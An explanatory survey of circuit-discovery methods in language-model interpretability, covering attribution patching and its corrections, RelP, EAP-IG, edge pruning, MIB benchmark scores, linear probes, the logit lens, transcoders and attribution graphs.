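When RelP computes gradients, it holds the attention weights, the factors that rescale activations between layers, and the curved part of each neuron's response constant at their values on the clean prompt. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP also halves the gradient of each. If the signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each signal by its gradient also gives 6, so the two results add up to 12, twice the product. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6.

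On 100 IOI prompts, RelP's scores matched the results of exact patching more closely than attribution patching's did, both in GPT-2 and in models from three other families. The gap was largest for the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found nearly perfect circuits for subject–verb agreement with about 200 neurons. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and took ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP.

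The gains were smaller for attention, perhaps partly because RelP holds the attention weights fixed. Its scores therefore leave out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, and the patch in the attention example would score exactly zero. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit have this kind of effect, since they steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. RelP's rules also depend on the model's architecture, so it takes more work to set up than a method that uses ordinary gradients.

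RelP and EAP-IG estimate the same thing but can produce very different rankings. When Li and Subramani ran both on the same examples, the rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.36.

### Why a good ranking can give a bad circuit

Even exact scores leave some problems unsolved, because each score describes only one component. For example, two components, A and B, might both have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. The output could need both components in one model, while either is enough in another.

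| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4AB | 4(A + B − AB) |
| Effect of patching A or B alone | −4 | 0 |
| Effect of patching both | −4 | −4 |
| Attribution patching score for each | −4 | 0 |
| Score for each with path-averaged gradients | −2 | −2 |
| Faithfulness of a circuit with only A | 0 | 1 |

When either component is enough, exact patching and attribution patching both miss A and B, just as they miss heads that have backups. Averaging the gradient along the path picks up both, because A and B change together as the prompts blend and each gets half the credit for their joint effect. This may help explain why EAP-IG sometimes finds more faithful circuits than exact patching. But EAP-IG gives the same scores in both models, so no cut-off can be right for both, since A alone is a perfect circuit when either component is enough and useless in the other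 model.

Patching two components together generally adds a term to the effect that depends on both changes. Zhang and Wang point out that single-component rankings leave these terms out, and that the number of calculations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components.

ACDC avoids part of this problem because it tests each edge without restoring the ones it has already deleted. Makou and colleagues compared it with EAP-IG on their copying task. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% with the same number of edges, and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many to become faithful.

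### Learning the whole circuit at once

Learned masks deal with joint effects more directly. In edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, each edge has an adjustable mask value m between 0 and 1, and the receiving component gets

m × (current value) + (1 − m) × (value on the contrasting prompt)

Each edge has a mask, m. At m = 1 the edge works normally, and at m = 0 its value from the contrasting prompt completely replaces its normal value. An optimiser adjusts all the masks together to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few edges as possible. It then rounds each mask to 1, which keeps the edge, or 0, which deletes it.

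This can separate the two models in the table. If both components are needed, deleting either one ruins the predictions, so the optimisation favours keeping both. If either is enough, the optimiser can delete one to use fewer edges, which would leave a circuit that is faithful but incomplete.

Masks require new training for each task and can use a lot of memory. Mueller and colleagues found that one mask method, uniform gradient sampling, became impractical on their larger models. An optimiser can also combine parts into a circuit that performs the task differently from the full model, as Drori showed in sparse transformers.

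*IBCircuit* (2026) also learns a mask over the whole circuit while limiting how much information can pass through it. It recovered the manually identified IOI circuit in GPT-2 small better than ACDC and attribution patching, but did worse than ACDC on the task of completing a range of years.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

MIB was designed to compare these methods under the same conditions. Mueller and colleagues chose four kinds of task: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, which they split into easy and hard sets. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on the tasks it could do reasonably well.

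They used two metrics, both based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so this metric favours circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and circuits lose points for doing either worse or better than the full model.

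Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, including the parts that make the right answer less likely. The table shows some CMD scores from their paper, plus RelP's scores on Llama from Arora and colleagues. The two versions of EAP-IG blend either the inputs or the activations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Easy science, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
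|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
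| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| RelP | – | – | – | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG with blended inputs was the best method on average on both metrics. Scoring whole components worked poorly, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, so the circuit quickly reaches the size limit.

Exact edge patching was best on IOI in GPT-2 but far behind the gradient methods on Qwen. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may have lowered its scores. They also note that it measures each edge separately and can miss joint effects. So a method can't be judged only by how closely it matches exact patching. RelP, for example, correlated far better with exact patching than plain EAP did in some earlier tests, but both had an average CMD of 0.08 over five tasks on Llama.

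CMD gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges. This is a weakness because people can usually study only the smallest circuits in detail. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 5% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as most of the GPT-2 scores in the table. This weighting may be part of the reason EAP-IG does so well on MIB and so badly at ACDC's circuit sizes in the experiments by Makou and colleagues.

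### The 2025 shared task and later methods

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition in which three teams tried to improve on these results. Most of their entries combined or refined existing scores.

Mondorf and colleagues started edge pruning from EAP-IG's scores instead of from scratch, then averaged the resulting scores with those from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. For IOI in GPT-2, this raised the CPR from 1.85 with EAP-IG (inputs) to 2.43. On the colour questions in Qwen, it cut the CMD from 0.08 to 0.04.

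Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected edges. They discarded edges whose scores changed sign across samples of the data, and reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores. This gave some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 for IOI in Qwen, but it did much worse than plain EAP on the colour questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

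Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but did worse on the same task in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57. The organisers found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric. Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks, and nobody compared how much computation the methods used.

Later methods haven't settled the matter either. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents a search method designed to account for interactions between components. In the paper's comparison on MIB's public test data, this method had a better CMD than Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, but a lower CPR.

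Most of that lead in CPR came from circuits that outperformed the full model. The same caution applies to older scores. EAP-IG (inputs) has a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma, which means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. EAP-IG is still a common starting point, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package that includes most of these methods, recommends it as the default.

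## How can a researcher tell which cheap scores are wrong?

A gradient score doesn't show how wrong it might be. A score near zero may mean that a component does nothing or that the gradient doesn't capture its effect, and the only sure way to tell is to run the patch that the score was supposed to replace. Zhang and Wang propose a check based on how quickly the gradient changes. Attribution patching treats the gradient as constant, so its estimates are most likely to be wrong where the gradient changes quickly.

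### An estimate of the error

Zhang and Wang divide the error of attribution patching into two parts, where d is again the change in a component's activation:

true effect − estimate = ½dᵀHd + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes with the activation. If the activation is a single number, the first part is half the second derivative times d². This quadratic part would be the whole error if the metric's curvature were constant. The remainder comes from changes in curvature between the original and patched activations. Its maximum size grows with the cube of d, so it matters most for large patches.

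The reliability score compares the quadratic part with the estimate:

reliability score = |½dᵀHd| ÷ |estimate|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. A score of 0.4 predicts an error about 40% as large as the estimate. If the remainder is at most a quarter of the quadratic part, the error must be between 30% and 50% of the estimate. Researchers can only estimate the limit on the remainder. Zhang and Wang estimated it by measuring the curvature at three points along each patch. The actual remainder stayed within the estimated limit in 82.4% of cases in GPT-2 small and 95.0% in Gemma-2 2B.

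The Hessian for the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream has about 590,000 entries, but the program doesn't have to build it. It takes the dot product of the gradient and d, then runs a second backward pass to find how that number changes with the activation. The result is the Hessian–vector product, Hd, and taking its dot product with d gives dᵀHd.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang combine these calculations into a workflow with three steps:

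1. Screen all the components with attribution patching.
2. Flag each component whose reliability score is above a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates by adding the quadratic part to them.

A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so the multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, recalculates the gradient and the quadratic part at the start of each, and adds the results. This takes 2K backward passes.

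The table applies both versions to the simple functions from the previous section. The first row covers the component that contributes 3a − 0.1a². In the other rows, an attention head contributes four times its attention weight, and the patch changes the gap between two attention scores.

| Patch | True effect | Estimate | Reliability score | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
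| Activation from 2 to 1 | −2.70 | −2.60 | 0.04 | −2.70 | −2.70 |
| Score gap from 6 to 0 | −1.99 | −0.06 | 3.0 | −0.24 | −1.95 |
| Score gap from −2 to 4 | 3.45 | 2.52 | 2.3 | 8.28 | 3.54 |
| Score gap from 0 to 6 | 1.99 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 2.03 |

The reliability score correctly flags the second and third rows, but the one-step correction hardly helps in one case and makes the other much worse. The last row is more troubling because its reliability score is perfect even though the estimate is three times too large. The attention curve is steepest at a gap of 0 and has no curvature there, so nothing at that starting point shows that the slope is about to fall.

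Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components on the IOI task keeps 91% of the improvement with 26% of the computation. But the reliability score and the one-step correction use the same quadratic part. After computing the score, a researcher needs only one addition to make the correction, so skipping it for unflagged components avoids almost no computation. Flags are more useful for deciding where to use a slower method, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

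### Why a component's own curvature is a poor guide

Zhang and Wang found that a component's local curvature, for example how sharply a neuron's response curve bends, is a poor predictor of the error. Looking only at the component is quicker, but the error also depends on everything the signal passes through afterwards.

Local curvature can't distinguish good estimates from bad ones for attention heads, because it is zero for every head. The network multiplies a head's output by fixed weights and adds the result to the residual stream, and both operations are linear. Any error in the estimate comes from later attention weights, neurons and rescaling steps, which the network-level Hessian includes.

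Local curvature can also be misleading for neurons. The output of the common GeLU neuron is almost flat for strongly negative inputs and nearly linear for strongly positive ones. If a patch moves the input from −4 to 4, the neuron switches on, but the curvature at the starting point is close to zero.

A neuron's own response can still cause errors. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when Zhang and Wang scored neurons before the activation function (the step that produces the curved response) and 4.3% when they scored them after it. An exact patch has the same effect in either place, so most of the difference probably comes from treating the activation function as a straight line. Scoring neurons after this step avoids most of the error without any correction.

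### Results by model and task

Zhang and Wang compared the corrected scores with exact patching on three tasks: IOI, completing a range of years, and completing factual statements. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
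|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Years | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Years | Llama-3.1 8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
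| Facts | Gemma-2 2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Facts | Llama-3.1 8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Facts | Gemma-2 9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

Five-step correction removed most of the error on IOI in four of the five models. It did far less for factual statements, where the initial errors were largest. Zhang and Wang also report a drop from 7.4% to 0.6% for Gemma-2 2B on the years task. That result is hard to interpret because, as they note, Gemma splits the two-digit years the task depends on into separate tokens.

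On IOI in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that a single quadratic curve no longer describes the metric, as in the third row of the earlier example. Three steps were enough to prevent the overshoot, and accuracy stopped improving after about ten.

Even then, the error remained near 18%. Integrated gradients did no better, with an error of 17.3% using ten gradients and 18.5% using 35. In principle, averaging the gradient over enough points along a single component's patch gives the patch's exact effect, so something other than the number of steps seems to limit both methods here.

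The median error across all heads and prompts was much smaller than the errors for these five heads. It ranged from 4% to 7% in four models, and the one-step correction cut it by 72–90%. Errors also depend on the type of component. For autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2 small, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching, so a reliability score would have little error to detect.

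### A head that fell just below the cut-off

One attention head in GPT-2 small shows what a correction can change. Head 11 in layer 4, or L4H11, is part of the IOI circuit. Over 50 prompts, its average scores were:

| Method | Effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The gradient estimate for L4H11 was 0.174, but the true effect was 4.4 times that. If a researcher had selected the top 26 heads, the size of the hand-made circuit, L4H11 would have been the only head wrongly excluded. Its quadratic part was 0.230, so its reliability score was 0.230 ÷ 0.174 = 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3. The corrected score was about half the true effect, but large enough to put the head back among those selected.

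The correction barely changed the overall ranking. Its rank correlation with exact patching was 0.568 before and 0.567 after. The benefit came from a few components near the cut-off, where a modest error determines whether researchers examine a component further.

But more accurate scores don't always produce better circuits. Zhang and Wang also ran edge-level versions on MIB, using the circuit–model distance (CMD), where lower is better. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the five-step correction reduced the CMD from 0.38 to 0.33, but the one-step version raised it to 0.93. On the same task in Llama-3.1 8B, the five-step correction raised the CMD from 0.03 to 0.38, even though it had cut the error on the most important heads from 19.8% to 3.5%.

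Exact patching is part of the problem because it doesn't isolate one component's contribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that an exact patching result also includes interaction effects. When a behaviour needs two components, like A and B in the earlier example, each measurement includes the whole effect, so adding the two measurements counts that effect twice. A corrected gradient score reproduces this double counting more accurately than an uncorrected one.

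### How much testing the flag saves

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of components. Its recall was 89%, meaning that it flagged 89% of the bad estimates, and its precision was 36%, meaning that 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. For every 1,000 components, that gives approximately:

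| | Bad estimate | Acceptable estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| Passed | 18 | 582 | 600 |
| Total | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |

Overall, 16% of the estimates are bad. The share is 36% among flagged estimates and 3% among the rest. Running an exact patch on each of the 400 flagged components will find 144 bad estimates, or one for every 2.8 tests, compared with one for about every 6.2 tests if components are chosen at random. Testing only the flagged components takes 60% fewer exact patches than testing every component, but it misses 18 bad estimates.

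Most flags are false alarms, and the proportion would be higher in a model with fewer bad estimates. Suppose only 20 estimates in 1,000 were bad, and the score still flagged 89% of them and about 30% of the acceptable ones. It would flag about 18 bad estimates and 299 acceptable ones, so only 6% of the flags would be correct. The share of components flagged also varies between experiments, and the same threshold flagged only 7% in another test on Pythia-410M.

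Researchers can skip some of the flagged components because a large relative error may be tiny in absolute terms. Multiplying the reliability score by the size of the estimate gives the predicted error, which shows whether the component could move past the cut-off. If the score is 2 and the estimate is 0.001, the predicted error is only 0.002.

Zhang and Wang measure the reliability score's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the score is higher for a randomly chosen bad estimate than for a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC on Pythia-410M was 0.70. But when they divided components into quarters by the size of the patch or of the true effect, the AUC was above 0.97 in the upper three quarters for every model they tested.

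They don't explain how the two results fit together, but the second leaves out the lowest quarter. Small effects easily produce large relative errors, so many of the bad estimates may be in that quarter. By a rough calculation, if the score ranks bad estimates correctly 97% of the time in the upper three quarters and 50% of the time in the lowest, an overall AUC of 0.70 would require about 57% of the bad estimates to be in the lowest quarter. Alternatively, typical scores may differ between quarters, so that the score works well within each quarter but less well across all of them together.

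If the first explanation is right, the score is least reliable for the components that matter least. A researcher can't use this directly, because sorting components by true effect requires the exact tests that the score is supposed to avoid. The researcher can, however, sort them by patch size before running any exact tests. A researcher who uses one threshold for all components should expect the accuracy of the pooled result.

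The 18 bad estimates that pass also need a check. Kramár and colleagues suggest excluding the components with high gradient scores and then patching random subsets of the rest. If a component with a large effect remains, patching some of these subsets should also have a large effect. Suppose each subset contains half of the 600 components that passed. The chance that ten independent subsets all omit a particular component is 1 in 1,024. The check can still fail if another component in the subset cancels the effect, but it limits how large a missed effect is likely to be, and it doesn't require 600 separate tests.

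### Exact tests as the fix

Once a researcher has chosen the doubtful components, testing them exactly is often quicker than correcting their estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both methods in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In their setup, one Hessian–vector product, used for the correction, took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they could run the patches in batches.

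They also introduced Guided-AP, which uses a few exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. The table compares it with the alternatives for a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2 9B on the IOI task. Error is the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
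| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of the whole layer. This is a serious weakness in the last step of screen, flag and fix, because an approximate correction is worthwhile only if it is faster than exact patching. Zhang and Wang had reported that the one-step correction took only about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching, but that figure does not compare it with exact patching.

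### Correcting the estimates that nobody tested

An exact patch measures a component's true effect, and therefore the error in its gradient estimate. Guided-AP relies on these errors often being similar, so measuring some of them makes it possible to correct the rest. For example, many neurons' estimates may be slightly too low on a single prompt.

With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, the method works as follows:

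1. Run attribution patching and sort the neurons by the size of their estimates.
2. Divide them into eight equal groups and choose eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
3. Patch the pilot neurons exactly, subtract each estimate from the true effect, and take the median of these errors.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
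5. Use the exact effects for the 256 tested neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

For example, if five pilot errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03. Adding it to an untested neuron's estimate of 0.10 gives 0.13. Adding the mean error, about 0.20, would make most estimates worse. In the tests on IOI, correcting with the median reduced the error by 17.3%, while correcting with the mean reduced it by only 5.0%.

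The pilot also has to represent ordinary neurons. Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and used it to correct the others. In eight of nine settings, this was worse than no correction, and on IOI in Gemma it nearly doubled the error.

The table shows how much Guided-AP reduced the average error compared with spending the same running time on exact patches for the largest estimates.

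| Model | IOI | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

Rounding errors account for some of this. When the researchers recalculated the true effects with higher numerical precision in the output step, the reductions on Gemma were 10–23% instead of 17–26%.

The method is worthwhile when most of the untested errors have the same sign and are close to their median. The shift must also help more than using the pilot patches on the largest estimates would have. In Gemma, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in about half of the cases, though that share varied by task. The pilot captured 96–97% of the benefit of the best possible shift, and a pilot of 32 would have done about as well as one of 64.

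Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. On IOI, getting the average error on Gemma below 1% took 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer by testing the largest estimates, but 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. For subject–verb agreement, testing the largest estimates took only 32 patches, and Guided-AP took almost three times as long. On factual statements, Guided-AP only got the error down to 1.2%.

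The correction helps little if a researcher only wants the most important neurons, since both methods found nearly all of the top ten on Gemma. It is more useful when the analysis depends on the effects of many components, including small ones.

### Learning from earlier prompts

Errors can also recur across prompts. In a small example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted errors on another. A researcher can therefore measure a component's error on a few calibration prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect over many new prompts.

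Zhang and colleagues tried this on the attention heads of two Qwen models. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements over 50 calibration prompts, then estimated each head's average effect on 100 new prompts without any further patches. For factual statements, their estimates of these averages had 75% less error than uncorrected attribution patching in Qwen3 8B and 79% less in Qwen2.5 7B. The measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads, and the others kept their original estimates.

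Estimating the averages directly from the measured effects would have given 6 to 15 times as much error. A head's effect can vary a lot between prompts while the gradient's error stays about the same, so a few measurements are enough to estimate that error more accurately than the average effect.

The correction raised the error on IOI by about 5% in Qwen3 and 52% in Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias for Qwen2.5, because the calibration patches went mainly to heads with large estimates on each prompt, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical. For subject–verb agreement, the error fell by 19% and 25%, but the intervals were too wide to establish a gain.

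A correction to an average helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If the average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05. A correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15, and one of −0.02 leaves 0.12, so both make the estimate worse.

### Why verification needs size and correction needs sign

Calibration measurements can also help a researcher decide which heads to test on each new prompt, but this requires different information. Imagine two heads with these errors on four prompts:

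| Head | Errors on four prompts | Average error | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the pattern continues, adding 0.2 to every estimate for B removes its error without a test. No fixed correction works for A, so A is the head that needs an exact test. A researcher who ranked the heads by average error would test B instead and leave an error of 0.5 in A. To estimate average effects over many prompts, A needs neither a test nor a correction, because its errors cancel.

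Guided-AP therefore estimates the two quantities separately. It computes the correction from the signed errors and uses the expected size of the remaining error to choose which heads to test. On a single prompt, there are no earlier measurements to estimate this size from, so it uses the size of the gradient estimate instead.

Learning which heads to test worked less well than correcting averages. Zhang and colleagues projected the results to an analysis of 10,000 prompts with 16 exact tests each, and compared the learned choices with testing the heads with the largest estimates, using the same total compute. The learned choices reduced the error by 12% on IOI in Qwen3 but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5. On factual statements, they raised it by 20% and 18% in the two models, because the heads with the largest estimates already included those with the largest errors.

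A variant that learns from random measurements of curvature did better on factual statements when it had 128 tests per prompt, reducing error by 31% and 35%. It uses Hessian–vector products only on the calibration prompts, so the computation they require is spread over the whole analysis.

These methods justify the computation used for calibration only in long analyses. The projected break-even point was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts where correcting averages helped, and between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts, with 16 tests per prompt, where learning what to test helped. For an analysis of 100 prompts, testing the largest estimates was the better use of computation in every setting.

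## What can probes, replacement models and small models reveal in advance?

A gradient score predicts the result of a particular patch, so a researcher can run the patch and measure the score's error. Other proxies detect things that often accompany a mechanism, such as information stored in a layer or a similar circuit in a smaller model. They don't predict the result of any single experiment, and their value depends on how reliably those things accompany the mechanism.

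### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total gives the prediction. A probe needs one forward pass per labelled example and very little training, so a researcher can fit one to every layer. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the information about language that activations contain.

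An accurate probe shows that a later component could read the property with a weighted sum, but not that any component does. In an imaginary model that chooses between "is" and "are", two neurons each have an activation of 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. The logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equals three times the first neuron's activation, and the second neuron has no effect on this difference.

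| Neuron | Probe accuracy | Logit difference for a plural subject | After swapping in the singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 100% | 3 | 3 |

Both probes have perfect accuracy, and only the swap shows that the answer depends on neuron 1 alone. Unused information like this can easily occur in a transformer. The words "key" and "keys" have different initial activations, and the residual stream can carry that difference to later layers even if nothing there uses it.

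In a real network, the researcher would make the swap along the direction the probe has learned and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the verb changes, the model's answer depends on something along that direction. If it doesn't, another copy of the information may still be producing the answer.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing either. If one neuron holds x₁ and another holds x₂, no weighted sum can separate the inputs whose XOR is 1 from those whose XOR is 0, although one more layer of neurons could compute it.

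A probe can also succeed by reading the wrong property. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) studied a worst case, in which a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only examples of male professors and female nurses. It can do this perfectly from gender alone, and more test examples of the same kind won't expose the problem. A researcher needs examples that separate gender from profession, or a way to see what the classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues had a person inspect the features behind the classifier's answers, then ablated those unrelated to profession.

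### The logit lens

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the word the model would predict if it stopped there. It needs no training or labels, only a forward pass and a small calculation for each layer. On the IOI task, a sharp rise in the score for "Mary" at some layer would suggest that components in that layer write the answer, so a researcher could start patching there.

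The final step can only read information in the format that the last layer uses. Suppose the final step reads the name from the first number in the residual stream, but layer 5 stores the name in the second number and layer 9 copies it to the first. The logit lens doesn't show the name before layer 9, even though patching the second number after layer 5 would change the answer. Nonsense from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't computed the answer.

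One remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. But like a probe, a learned translation may recover information that the model never uses.

The logit lens can also miss components that act through attention. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit mostly signal a position, so their output can help the model predict "Mary" without resembling it.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

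Probes find only the properties that a researcher thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels, by rewriting each activation as

activation = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + constant + error

Training rewards a small error and few active features. An autoencoder usually has many more features than the activation has numbers (64 times as many in the ones Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M), but only a few are active for any one token.

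Marks and colleagues used these features as circuit components for subject–verb agreement. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2 2B. Explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Arora and colleagues later found that MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, which makes that gap look smaller. Part of the difference between the two results may be that Marks and colleagues counted any single number in an activation as a neuron, including those in the residual stream.

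The feature circuits also included error terms, which have no interpretation. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely reduced the model's performance, so the features alone leave out something the model needs, even if they are easy to read.

Autoencoders describe what a layer contains but not how the model computed it. The path from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it may run through thousands of neurons. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again using few active features.

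Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that the influence of one transcoder feature on a later one then splits into two factors:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × fixed connection weight

If the weight is 0.5, an earlier feature contributes 1.5 when its strength is 3 and 0.5 when its strength is 1. The strength depends on the prompt, but the weight doesn't, so a researcher can read general connections directly from the transcoder. This holds for direct connections at the same token position. Contributions that pass through an attention head also depend on where the head attends. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the strongest connections were to word fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggested that the feature detects surnames, mostly Polish ones, before anyone had looked at text that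 activated it.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Of these, six transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

### What an attribution graph explains

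A replacement model is a more interpretable model that imitates the original model's internal computation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

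The researchers kept the original attention layers and replaced all the MLPs. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors built up from layer to layer.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term to restore the part of each MLP's output that the replacement model misses, and they hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values. These changes force the output to match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

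The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge gives the amount one node adds to another. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, while the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by only 20%.

One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's first letter, and these activate others that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, possibly because it mainly affects where the model attends.

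The replacement models leave a lot out:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Error terms have outputs but no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

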